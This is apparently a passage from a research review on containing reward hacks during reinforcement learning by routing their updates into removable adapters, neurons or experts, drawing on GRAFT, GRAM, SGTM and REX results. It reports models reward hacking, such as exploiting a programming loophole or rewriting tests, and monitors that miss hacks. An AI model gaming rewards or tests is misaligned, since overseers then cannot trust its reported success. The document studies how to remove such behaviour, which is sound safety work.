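Fine-tuning on harmful examples also suggests that a low-rank change to the weights can be enough to produce unwanted behaviour. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter, trained on synthetic advice, made a model broadly misaligned. It describes other work in which adapters trained on different harmful tasks changed the weights in similar directions. If reward hacks overlap in the same way, a few directions could hold several of them.

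Raising the rank has shown little benefit in reinforcement learning. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which combines a maths reward with guidance from a teacher model, the average reward varied only between 0.824 and 0.844 for ranks from 8 to 128. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that a high rank could even do harm when they trained Qwen3-8B on a hard set of maths problems, using the same protocol at every rank.

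| Rank | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 4 | 10.9 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 32 | 87.2 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

Larger batches did not prevent the collapse, and at those batch sizes rank 64 failed too. The failed adapters concentrated their changes in a few directions and left most of their nominal rank unused.

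Thinking Machines trained the same base model on a broader version of the same dataset, tuning the learning rate for each setting, and saw almost identical progress at different ranks. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to the combined effect of batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and other training choices. The collapse therefore shows the risk of training a large adapter with settings chosen for a small one, but it does not show that rank 128 is too high in general.

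### Why separating a hack is harder than holding it

A quarantine must also take up the hack while a second adapter, which the developer keeps, learns the task. If both adapters change the same matrix, its weights become

$$W + B_{\text{quar}}A_{\text{quar}} + B_{\text{kept}}A_{\text{kept}},$$

leaving out the constant $\alpha/r$, which is the same for both. The sum is equivalent to one adapter of twice the rank, with half of its read-write pairs marked for deletion.

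Ward and colleagues explain the difficulty with an extreme case. Replace each adapter with a free matrix, so that the weights are $W+\Delta_{\text{quar}}+\Delta_{\text{kept}}$. The loss depends only on the sum, which means that

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_{\text{quar}}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_{\text{kept}}}$$

on every example, whatever either matrix has already learned. Under plain gradient descent, an unflagged hack changes both matrices identically, and the kept one always receives half of the update.

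Absorption is then impossible, because the quarantine would receive no more than its half of the update even if it were full of hacking features. Inoculation could still help, because it shrinks the gradient for both matrices. Routing would still keep flagged hacks out of the kept matrix.

Real low-rank adapters can escape this even split. Take a single position in the text, with layer input $x$ and output $y$. Write $\delta=\partial L/\partial y$ for the gradient at the output, so that the gradient for the full matrix is $G=\delta x^\top$. Changing the factors of adapter $i$ slightly changes the weights by $dB_i\,A_i + B_i\,dA_i$. Matching this against $G$ gives the gradients, which *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) also derives:

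$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_i}=G A_i^\top=\delta\,(A_i x)^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i}=B_i^\top G=(B_i^\top\delta)\,x^\top.$$

The update to $B_i$ depends on how strongly the adapter already reads this input. The update to $A_i$ depends on how strongly the adapter already writes in the direction that would change the loss. A small gradient-descent step of size $\eta$ reduces the loss by $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient, so adapter $i$ contributes

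$$\eta\left(\|A_i x\|^2\|\delta\|^2+\|B_i^\top\delta\|^2\|x\|^2\right).$$

The read strength is $\|A_i x\|$ and the write strength is $\|B_i^\top\delta\|$. If $x$ and $\delta$ have length 1, the quarantine's share is the sum of its squared read and write strengths divided by the same sum over both adapters. The strengths below are invented to show how this share could change.

| Situation | Quarantine (read, write) | Kept adapter (read, write) | Quarantine's share |
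|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 50% |
| Flagged hacks have trained $B_{\text{quar}}$ | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 83% |
| They have also changed $A_{\text{quar}}$ | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 89% |
| Two free matrices | does not apply | does not apply | 50% |

The write strength grows first because $B$, like the output weights of GRAFT's neurons, starts at zero. Adam would change these shares, as in the earlier two-branch calculation.

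The quarantine's advantage covers only the directions that flagged hacks have trained, and it extends to any honest attempts that share them.

### Why a higher rank may separate less

Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the identical-gradient effect to build up even at low rank, leaving the two adapters with similar representations. They regard a full-rank adapter as close to a free matrix. Together, these two views suggest that raising the rank beyond what a hack needs could make separation worse, though nobody appears to have tested this.

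The random starting values give one reason to expect it. The squared read strength is a sum of $r$ random squares, so its typical variation between adapters, relative to its average, is about $\sqrt{2/r}$. That is 141% at rank 1, 50% at rank 8, 25% at rank 32 and 13% at rank 128. Two high-rank adapters therefore start out reading any given input about equally strongly, as two free matrices effectively do. Two rank-1 adapters may differ a lot, but the difference is random, so the kept adapter is as likely as the removable one to read hacks more strongly.

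Training could overcome this. Adam moves individual weights by roughly similar amounts whatever the rank, so training on flagged hacks might redirect a large quarantine as thoroughly as a small one. The prediction is most reliable for the first few training steps.

Averaging over random starts can't by itself explain why neurons would separate better, because two wide groups of random neurons also respond about equally at first. Neurons have the advantage of being nonlinear, so a neuron's gate can nearly shut on honest attempts and open on hacks, whereas a row of $A$ always responds in proportion to the input. Each GRAFT branch also has its own hidden neurons, so the two branches are not equivalent to two changes to one matrix.

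### GRAFT and GRAM disagree about adapters

Ward and colleagues tried low-rank adapters in GRAFT and found that the adapters localised behaviour less well than added neurons did. They give no figures for the difference.

The opposing evidence comes from GRAM, a pretraining method that makes knowledge removable by adding a separate module for each subject to a core network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) compared modules made of neurons with modules made of low-rank adapters in a 100-million-parameter model. Each module had 10% as many parameters as the core feed-forward blocks, which corresponds to a rank of about 51 under the paper's sizing formula.

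Roland and colleagues compared the two forms of the module by compute ratio, the fraction of a baseline model's training compute that would give the same loss. Across three runs of each version, the form made little difference to the ratios for general text, retained subjects or removed subjects. They also tried both forms in a different method, which first trains the core and then fine-tunes a separate module for each subject. Changing the training method affected the results more than changing the form did.

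Correct labels alone seem unlikely to explain why GRAM's result differs from GRAFT's. Every example in GRAM's comparison had a correct label, while GRAFT's monitor misses hacks. But text on a specialised subject there always updated the module for that subject and also updated the core about half the time. Many updates from unwanted data therefore reached both sets of parameters, much as they would with a monitor that missed half of the hacks at random.

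The data each module receives is a stronger candidate explanation. GRAM usually switches its modules off for general text. In this comparison, it switched on one randomly chosen module for about a fifth of general batches, so each of the four modules ran on about 5% of them. GRAFT's quarantine runs on every target attempt and also trains on the honest ones. When few attempts are flagged, its two adapters train on nearly the same data, and the identical-gradient effect can repeatedly make them more alike.

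The difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning could also matter, because GRAM's modules develop alongside the core instead of sharing a finished model's features. The measures differ too, and models with nearly the same average text loss might still have different hack rates.

GRAM's result is still a reason not to rely too heavily on the gradient argument. Its core contains the full weight matrices, which are also trainable, so each low-rank module competed with a matrix of unrestricted rank, and the method still separated the subjects. Rank 51 was also fairly high for a model whose layers pass only 640 numbers per position. A high rank evidently does not always prevent separation when the module rarely runs on other data.

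Neurons are better supported than low-rank adapters for a quarantine that runs on all target attempts, but only by one comparison without figures. GRAM gives no reason to avoid low-rank adapters if a developer can label unwanted data well and switch the quarantine off for most other data.

### Starting two adapters in opposite directions

A developer might influence the split by choosing the adapters' starting directions, because the split depends on what each adapter reads and writes. A pseudonymous researcher tried this in a 2026 blog post that Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work. The researcher trained two low-rank adapters on Qwen3-4B, using reinforcement learning on Wong and colleagues' programming loophole.

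The researcher first looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that could replace the monitor. They computed the average difference in activations between cheating and honest solutions across about 20 made-up pairs, then routed each attempt's update according to how well the attempt matched that difference. In an early test, the deployed model hacked on none of the test problems, compared with 32.3% without routing.

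A direction derived from texts about vampires and werewolves worked just as well, and a random one left a hack rate of 9.4%. The researcher traced this to a flaw in the set-up. Each early batch included four hacks from another source to speed up training, so almost any meaningful direction could separate those hacks from the model's own attempts. The test suggests that routing can separate two low-rank adapters in reinforcement learning when the hacks are very easy to recognise, but the directions were poor at identifying hacks among the model's own attempts.

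The next version had no monitor or routing. The researcher used the direction only to initialise the adapters, with opposite signs for the quarantine adapter and the kept adapter. After 30 training steps, the model hacked on 52.9% of test attempts. Resetting the quarantine adapter to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of problems.

The controls cast doubt on whether the chosen direction caused most of the drop. When the researcher reversed the signs, the deployed model hacked 22% of the time and solved 15%. That hack rate differs from the rate with the original signs by 2.5 percentage points, less than the 3.1 points that one of the 32 test prompts represents. In GRAFT's Countdown-Code experiment, deleting one of two branches trained without routing also left a hack rate of about 22%. Removing half of what a model has learned can therefore suppress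 much of its hacking even when training has not usefully separated the hacking from the rest.

The gradient calculation gives another reason for doubt. It squares the read and write strengths, so two adapters that differ only in the sign of a direction have equal shares. It might be better to use the idea to make the quarantine adapter read the hacking direction strongly and the kept adapter read it weakly.

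The other initialisations in the comparison do not answer the question. Those models kept their whole adapter at deployment, so their runs tested whether a starting point could prevent hacking without any deletion. The models also trained for 40 steps instead of 30.

### Using several adapters at once

A developer might want a separate quarantine for each kind of hack, or might train kept adapters on different tasks and combine them later. Both plans require each adapter to work while others are active.

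In pretraining experiments with an 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM's neuron modules with low-rank adapters fine-tuned separately on a frozen core. Each adapter had as many parameters as a neuron module, giving it a rank of about 128. With only the virology adapter active, the model did well on virology. Adding the adapters for the other three subjects made performance worse in every category. Virology performance stayed high when all of GRAM's modules were active, although GRAM had never trained with all of them active at once.

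This comparison changed both the training method and the form of the module, so it does not show that low-rank adapters combine badly in general. GRAM occasionally switches on a random module while training its core, which may make the core more robust to extra modules. The adapters were trained separately, without this step. Roland and colleagues say they do not yet have a clear explanation.

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) describes other fine-tuning work in which independently trained adapters performed well on all of their tasks after being merged by a method as simple as weighted averaging. Averaging four adapters equally cuts each one's effect to a quarter, whereas summing them keeps each effect at full strength, including any effect on text outside the adapter's subject. This may explain some of the difference.

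GRAFT avoids part of the problem because its two adapters are trained together and one is removed at deployment. Quarantines trained separately and then attached together would lack that protection and could also distort the model's exploration, a risk already noted for frozen adapters.

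## Dedicated neurons and how many to add

GRAFT's quarantine is a small set of new neurons beside each feed-forward block. Most of the evidence on how many neurons to add comes from pretraining experiments that removed knowledge.

### Inside a branch

Each branch has its own $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$. The first two produce the hidden state $h$, which contains $n$ numbers for a branch of width $n$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ converts $h$ into a change in the layer's output. SiLU leaves large positive outputs of $W_{\text{gate}}$ almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero, so the result controls how strongly each neuron responds. The pretrained models' own feed-forward blocks use the same design, called SwiGLU.

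The separate hidden states let two branches learn different amounts from the same attempt. Write $\delta$ for the gradient at the layer's output. For branch $i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{down},i}}=\delta\,h_i^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=W_{\text{down},i}^\top\,\delta.$$

The first gradient depends on how strongly the branch's own neurons activated. The second, which carries the learning signal back to $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, depends on the branch's own output weights. Once the two branches' weights differ, their updates differ too.

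The gates can make this difference large. Suppose a neuron's gate number is 3 on hacks and −3 on honest attempts. SiLU turns these into 2.86 and −0.14. If $W_{\text{up}}$ gives the same number in both cases, the neuron responds 20 times more weakly to honest attempts, and honest attempts change its output weights 20 times less. A row of a low-rank adapter with readings of 3 and −3 would respond equally strongly to both. Nobody has reported whether GRAFT's neurons learn gates like this.

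Each matrix has $d \times n$ weights per layer, where $d$ is the size of the layer's input. A branch therefore has $3dnL$ parameters over $L$ layers. For Qwen3-8B, that is 3 × 4,096 × 64 × 36, or 28.3 million.

| Model | $d$ | $n$ | $L$ | Parameters per branch | Both branches, as a share of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 16 | 30 | 0.83 million | about 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64 | 36 | 28.3 million | about 0.7% |
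| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 64 | 64 | 62.9 million | about 0.4% |

Each feed-forward block in Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, so the quarantine adds about 0.5% to its width. That was enough to hold the flagged hacks in Countdown-Code, and 16 neurons per layer were enough in the toy environments. Fewer might have been enough in both cases, but Ward and colleagues report no results for narrower branches.

### The gradient factor for unequal branches

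GRAFT's doubling of the quarantine's gradient on flagged attempts is right only if each branch would normally supply half of the change.

The two-branch calculation from earlier suggests a more general factor. This is an inference that nobody has tested. Let $q$ be the quarantine's share of the change that an ordinary update makes to a hack's score. If a flagged attempt updates only the quarantine, with its gradient multiplied by $c$, the change is $cq$ times the ordinary one. Keeping it the same requires

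$$c=\frac{1}{q}=1+\frac{n_{\text{kept}}\,s_{\text{kept}}^{\,p}}{n_{\text{quar}}\,s_{\text{quar}}^{\,p}},$$

where $n$ is a branch's width, $s$ is the strength of its neurons' response to the hack, and $p$ is 2 for plain gradient descent and 1 for the sign-like update.

| Quarantine width | Kept width | Strengths (quarantine, kept) | Factor, gradient descent | Factor, sign-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
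| 16 | 64 | 1, 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 64 | 3, 1 | 1.44 | 2.33 |
| 64 | 64 | 1, 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 64 | 3, 1 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 64 | 16 | 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 16 | 3, 1 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

A quarantine a quarter as wide as the kept branch would need a factor of 5 at the start of training. With a factor of 2, flagged hacks would initially spread at only 40% of their normal speed, and the monitor would act as a penalty. The start of training is also when a narrow quarantine absorbs the least. An experiment that narrowed the quarantine but left the factor at 2 would therefore also penalize flagged hacks, and either change could cause a bad result.

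The calculation also suggests that a factor of 2 becomes too large for equal branches as training goes on. Once the quarantine's features are three times as strong, doubling makes flagged hacks spread 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as they would without routing. This faster spread might help by making other hacks less worthwhile to discover, or it might crowd out honest attempts.

A developer could estimate the factor during training instead of fixing it. GRAFT already computes the kept branch's gradient both with and without the flagged attempts. After their scales are matched, the difference between the two shows how those attempts would have changed that branch. For each branch, the developer would square the flagged attempts' gradient for every parameter, divide by Adam's divisor for that parameter, and add up the results to get the totals $A_{\text{kept}}$ and $A_{\text{quar}}$. The factor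 would then be $1 + A_{\text{kept}}/A_{\text{quar}}$. GRAFT also clips large gradients, which might cancel part of the effect of a large factor.

Another option is to multiply the quarantine's output by a constant. A constant of 4 would give 16 neurons the same initial share as 64 under the sign-like update, and 2 would be enough under gradient descent. Ward and colleagues used such a constant for both branches in their Qwen3-32B experiment. Their settings give a value of 8 under the usual formula, compared with 1 in the reinforcement-learning runs, so a width of 64 is not quite comparable between the two. A larger constant would also increase the quarantine's share of updates from honest attempts.

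### Reserving neurons instead of adding them

A developer can set aside part of the network from the start of pretraining. Shilov and colleagues did this with SGTM in their bilingual model. They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where the knowledge to remove was biology. In each layer of that model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads.

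Reserving neurons at the start of pretraining leaves fewer for everything else, but none of them has a function yet. Deleting 64 existing neurons from a pretrained model would probably remove something useful, so adding neurons is the more natural choice for reinforcement learning.

The quarantine's share of the neurons was much smaller than the unwanted data's share of the training tokens (words or pieces of words). In the bilingual model, Spanish made up about 61% of the tokens, and the quarantine had 3% of the neurons. In the Wikipedia model, biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, and the quarantine had 1.6% of the neurons. Removal worked in both cases, so the quarantine's share of the model evidently does not need to be as large as the unwanted data's share of the corpus.

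Deleting reserved neurons can harm the rest of the model even if gradients were routed to them during training. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) pretrained a model on children's stories, some of which appeared many times. The repeated stories updated only the reserved neurons, and the other stories updated only the remaining neurons. Deleting the reserved neurons made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. All the neurons were active on every story, so the reserved neurons' output affected the errors that the remaining neurons learned to correct, and the remaining neurons came to depend on that output. The model never trained with its reserved neurons switched off. SGTM switches them off while training on some of the wanted text, and GRAFT's anchor updates serve the same purpose.

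### Leakage and model size

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the kept parameters learned from unlabelled unwanted text. This measure, called leakage, expresses the learning as a fraction of that text. They calculated it for the bilingual model in three steps.

1. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish.
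2. They trained a model with SGTM, leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled, then deleted the quarantine and measured the Spanish loss.
3. They found how many Spanish tokens would give an ordinary model the same loss, and divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens.

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled.

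Shilov and colleagues kept the quarantine at 64 neurons and one attention head per layer in all four models. Smaller models leaked more, although the quarantine took up a larger share of their neurons. The weight counts below are calculated from the models' published dimensions.

| Model size | Neurons per layer | Share reserved | Weights in the quarantine | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
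| 8 million | 512 | 12.5% | 0.11 million | 3,989 |
| 18 million | 1,024 | 6.3% | 0.25 million | 9,204 |
| 34 million | 1,536 | 4.2% | 0.54 million | 17,484 |
| 64 million | 2,048 | 3.1% | 1.18 million | 33,120 |

The quarantine's width was fixed, but its total size was not. The larger models had more layers and wider inputs, so the number of weights in the quarantine grew about elevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the training data grew about eightfold. These results show that leakage can fall while the reserved share of each layer shrinks, but not that a quarantine of fixed total size works better as the model grows. They also can't separate the effects of the reserved share, the quarantine's total capacity, the model's size and the amount of data.

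The leakage figures may also be too low, because deleting neurons can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere in the paper by fitting one adjustable number for each vocabulary item, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements for simplicity. The missing labels were random, so the experiment provides little evidence about a monitor that always misses the same kind of hack.

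Roland and colleagues instead kept each of GRAM's modules at roughly 10% of the core's width when they scaled up their pretraining experiments.

| Model size | Core width | Module width | Module as a share of the core | Parameters per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1,536 | 128 | 8.3% | 0.6 million |
| 100 million | 2,560 | 256 | 10.0% | 3.0 million |
| 200 million | 3,584 | 384 | 10.7% | 9.0 million |
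| 400 million | 4,864 | 512 | 10.5% | 22.4 million |
| 800 million | 6,400 | 640 | 10.0% | 49.2 million |
| 2 billion | 9,216 | 896 | 9.7% | 132.2 million |
| 5 billion | 12,288 | 1,216 | 9.9% | 351.3 million |

Removal improved with scale here too, but it improved about as much for models trained on filtered data, which have no modules, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of module size. The number of module parameters per token of specialised text also rose nearly sixfold from the smallest model to the largest.

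GRAM's module in the 5-billion-parameter model is about 12 times as large as GRAFT's quarantine in Qwen3-8B. The module had to store knowledge from a specialised literature, while GRAFT's quarantine only had to make a few behaviours more common.

### Signs of too little capacity

Deleting a quarantine can remove knowledge effectively even if the quarantine held little of it. In the Wikipedia experiment, deleting the 64 reserved neurons and the reserved head left the model with a biology loss that an ordinary model would reach with about 1% of the compute. But the model was already poor at biology before the deletion. An ordinary model could have matched it with 15% of the compute, which Shilov and colleagues call an 85% compute penalty.

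They then tried two wider quarantines. With 256 neurons, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. This suggests the earlier quarantine was too small, but they also changed how they masked gradients, which could also explain the drop.

| Neurons reserved | Kept parameters that biology text could also update | General text trained with the quarantine off |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | None | 10% |
| 128 | Feed-forward output weights | 10% |
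| 256 | Feed-forward output weights and word embeddings | 25% |

No two of these versions differ only in width, so the gain could have come from the extra neurons or from the looser masking, which let biology text train parameters that stay in the model. After deletion, the penalty on biology was 88% in the widest version and 99% in the narrowest, so more biology survived in the widest. This suggests that the looser masking played a part, since extra neurons in the quarantine would not obviously have that effect.

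Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of width better. They pretrained models on Wikipedia and treated each article as a separate source that someone might want to remove. Each layer had shared neurons that always ran and a pool of others, from which each article activated its own fixed, pseudo-random set. Their main model covered about 6 million articles. Each of its layers had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, and each article used 100 neurons from the pool.

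The sweep used a quarter of Wikipedia and varied the number of neurons per article from 50 to 250. They tested facts that appeared in only one article, dividing the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. With the article's own neurons on, this ratio rose from about 1 (no preference for the right answer) at 50 neurons to about 5.8 at 250. To imitate removal, they then switched on the neurons of the most similar other article instead. In that case, the number of neurons had no consistent effect on how well the model did.

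So width controlled how much the removable neurons stored but had little effect on what the model retained without them. The total pool also grew fivefold in this sweep, because Ghosal and colleagues kept the overlap between articles constant.

The result may not carry over to reward hacking. Every article had a correct label, so the sweep does not test what happens when a monitor misses a hack. The method also lets every article update the shared neurons and relies on other articles to overwrite what is unique to each. Reward hacks are less likely to be overwritten, because a model repeats the same few tricks across thousands of attempts and each success reinforces them in the kept parameters.

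A quarantine for reward hacking probably needs less capacity than one for biology. SGTM's quarantine had about 4.2 million weights for roughly 137 million tokens of biology. GRAFT's had 28.3 million weights for at most about 205,000 target attempts, and each attempt gave the model very little information to store.

In reinforcement learning, the removable parameters need to hold the hack well, even though nobody wants to use the version of the model that hacks, because preempted exploration and inoculation both depend on the full model hacking readily. The first sign of too little capacity might therefore be a full model that rarely uses the flagged hacks even though they earn full reward.

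### Signs of too much capacity

Extra neurons seem to do little harm if they rarely run on wanted data. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM on short stories with between 4 and 20 removable topics, each with its own module of 192 neurons per layer. At 20 topics, the modules together had 3,840 neurons per layer, about twice as many as the core. The core's compute ratio stayed around 0.88 as the number of topics grew. At most one module ran at a time, so most of the added width was inactive on any story. Removal became slightly worse with more topics, but each topic also had less data.

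In the earlier *Memorization Sinks* experiments, Ghosal and colleagues made 30% of each layer's neurons removable and varied the fraction of these that each story switched on. A fraction of 0.3 worked best, and at 0.7 the method no longer isolated memorised stories well. Raising the fraction gives each story more neurons, but it also increases the overlap between stories, so each neuron trains on more of them. The Wikipedia experiments separate these two effects, and the overlap seems to be the harmful one. Raising the overlap with the number of neurons held constant slightly increased what the shared neurons learned about individual articles, whereas adding neurons per article at constant overlap did no consistent harm.

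GRAM had a similar problem when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. On unlabelled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules together, much as GRAFT runs and updates both branches on unflagged attempts. The usual module size did not work well, so to get good performance they had to cut each module to 1.25% of the baseline's feed-forward width, or about 61 neurons, and the core to 95%. The five parts together were then exactly as wide as the baseline's feed-forward block.

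With these sizes, deleting all four modules left a compute ratio of 0.60 on the specialised subjects. The ratio was 0.85 both for filtering with the same labels missing and for low-rank adapters fine-tuned on a core that had trained on the unlabelled text. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

Roland and colleagues do not explain why the larger modules failed, but there are at least two plausible reasons. First, the modules may have learned too much general knowledge. Each module normally runs on about 5% of general text, but here it ran on more than half, and deleting it would have removed whatever the model had stored there. Second, larger modules require more compute. Four modules of the usual size would increase the compute needed for each unlabelled batch by about 22%. Under a fixed compute budget, the model would have to train on roughly 10% less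 text, which would lower its score even if the modules had not learned too much general knowledge.

The experiment doesn't show which reason is right, because the paper gives no results for the larger modules. The gap between 0.60 and 0.85 is between GRAM and other methods, so it doesn't measure the effect of module size. GRAM also sampled labelled specialised text three or four times as often as usual, which may have strengthened the modules. Roland and colleagues tested only the version with every module deleted, so it is unclear how much such small modules had learned about their subjects.

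The result is still encouraging for narrow quarantines, because what the modules had learned from labelled text must have mattered much more than their width. If the core and the modules had responded equally strongly to specialised text, then by the two-branch calculation the four modules together would have received only 5% of each unlabelled update. The core would have received the rest, and GRAM would probably have removed little more than filtering did.

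GRAFT resembles this version of GRAM more than the standard one, because its quarantine runs on every target attempt. But GRAFT freezes the original weights, so deleting the quarantine can remove only skills the model gained during reinforcement learning. A quarantine narrower than the kept branch might preserve more of those skills, so it is worth testing with an adjusted gradient factor.

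## Separate experts as containers

GRAFT's quarantine runs on every target attempt, so honest attempts train it too. A separate expert that runs only on some inputs could avoid this. The evidence on experts comes from removing knowledge from language models, except for one small reinforcement-learning experiment in a gridworld.

### How a learned router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many experts instead of a single feed-forward block. A small router scores all the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. For a token with hidden state $x$, the layer computes

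$$p=\operatorname{softmax}(W_r x),\qquad y=\sum_{i\in\text{Top-}k(p)}p_i\,E_i(x)+E_{\text{shared}}(x).$$

Here $W_r$ holds the router's weights and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The last term is a shared expert, included in some models, that runs on every token. The router learns along with the rest of the model, so nobody decides in advance what each expert will hold. Training usually adds a load-balancing penalty that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally.

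The experts in a standard mixture-of-experts model rarely match anything a developer would want to delete. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that these experts specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points. They then pretrained a model in which all the tokens in a document had to use experts from the same pool. The same cut lowered that model's accuracy by about 1 point. A standard model is therefore unlikely to contain an expert for rewriting tests, so a developer would probably have to create one.

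### Domain experts that replace one another

A simpler design chooses experts by data label instead of with a learned router. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, pretrained models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. Every layer had one expert for each kind of text, as large as an ordinary feed-forward block, and during training each text used only the expert for its kind.

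Deleting an expert removed much of what the model had learned about its domain. In a model that used 125 million parameters at a time, average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the affected domain rose from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model retrained without that domain. But the attention layers and input embeddings had trained on all eight domains, so Gururangan and colleagues warn that deletion does not guarantee complete forgetting.

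Each of these domains had at least 700 million words of training text. DEMix did much worse when Roland and colleagues tested it on Simple Stories, a set of children's stories with 48 topics. Four topics were removable, and the other 44 formed the core data. The table gives compute ratios, where a ratio of 1 means the model matches an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Method | Core topics | Retained removable topics | Deleted topics |
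|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

DEMix scored low on deleted topics, but it was just as poor at everything else, so the low score does not show that removal succeeded. Roland and colleagues attribute the poor overall performance to the lack of a shared core. Each expert has to relearn the basics of the language, and an expert for a single topic has little text to learn them from.

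That explains the retained topics better than the core ones, since the core expert had 44 topics to learn from. The sampling may also have mattered, because the original DEMix recipe trains every expert on the same amount of data. If Roland and colleagues kept that rule, the core expert received only about a fifth of the training, which would fit a ratio of 0.25.

Missing labels cause a different problem. In the forest-story comparison described earlier, Cloud and colleagues found that when some stories had no label, deleting DEMix's forest expert made the model better at forest stories. The remaining expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

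A quarantine built this way could not absorb unflagged hacks, because it would never run on them. Reinforcement learning also creates a timing problem, since the model needs an expert to write an attempt, and the monitor judges the attempt only afterwards.

### Small modules beside an always-active core

GRAM keeps the labels but adds a core that runs on all text:

$$y=E_{\text{core}}(x)+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(x),\qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

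The label sets $m_i$, which switches a module on or off. A module needs to learn only what its subject adds to the core, so it can be much smaller than a DEMix expert. GRAFT has a similar structure, with the frozen model and the kept branch acting as the core.

Roland and colleagues also varied how often text on a removable topic updated the core as well as its own module.

| Share of topic batches that updated the core | Core topics | Retained removable topics | Deleted topics |
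|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, the topic's text could also update the core, but deleting the module still lowered the ratio from 1.04 to 0.89. The module apparently specialised somewhat because it ran on all of its own topic's text but only about an eighth of the core text. This is encouraging for containing hacks that update both sets of parameters. However, correct labels determined when each module ran, and an unflagged hack has no such label.

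A developer might want a separate module for each kind of hack. GRAM's test with 4 to 20 modules, described earlier, suggests that having many modules is not itself a problem. The ratio stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 for retained topics and between about 0.65 and 0.74 for deleted topics. A short round of fine-tuning on the deleted topics raised their ratio to between 0.71 and 0.84.

For reward hacking, a single quarantine still seems the better starting point. Separate modules would divide a limited supply of flagged hacks, so each would be less likely to learn features that several hacks share. An unanticipated kind of hack would have no module.

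### Reserved experts in a model with a learned router

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, added removable experts to models after pretraining. Their method, REX, aims to remove hazardous knowledge of biology or cybersecurity. They tested it on three open models with 128 or 256 experts per layer.

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that run much more often on hazardous text than on general text. Copy them to create eight new experts, and scale down the originals.
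2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them and updates only the original ones. Both kinds update the router.
3. During this training, add penalties that push the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them.
4. Delete the new experts. Then apply a light unlearning step to the remaining model, which scrambles its internal activations on hazardous text.

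Copying existing experts gives the new ones the basic skills that DEMix's experts had to learn from scratch. It also makes the container large. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the eight new experts per layer add roughly a billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GRAFT's quarantine in Qwen3-8B. Jin and colleagues used eight in every setting, so their results don't show whether fewer would be enough.

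The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | Experts deleted | Experts deleted, then unlearning | Unlearning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% |

On its own, deleting the new experts left much of the knowledge in the model, and the unlearning step accounted for most of the removal. But the new experts did contain the knowledge, since putting them back into the Qwen3.5 model after unlearning raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead had almost no effect.

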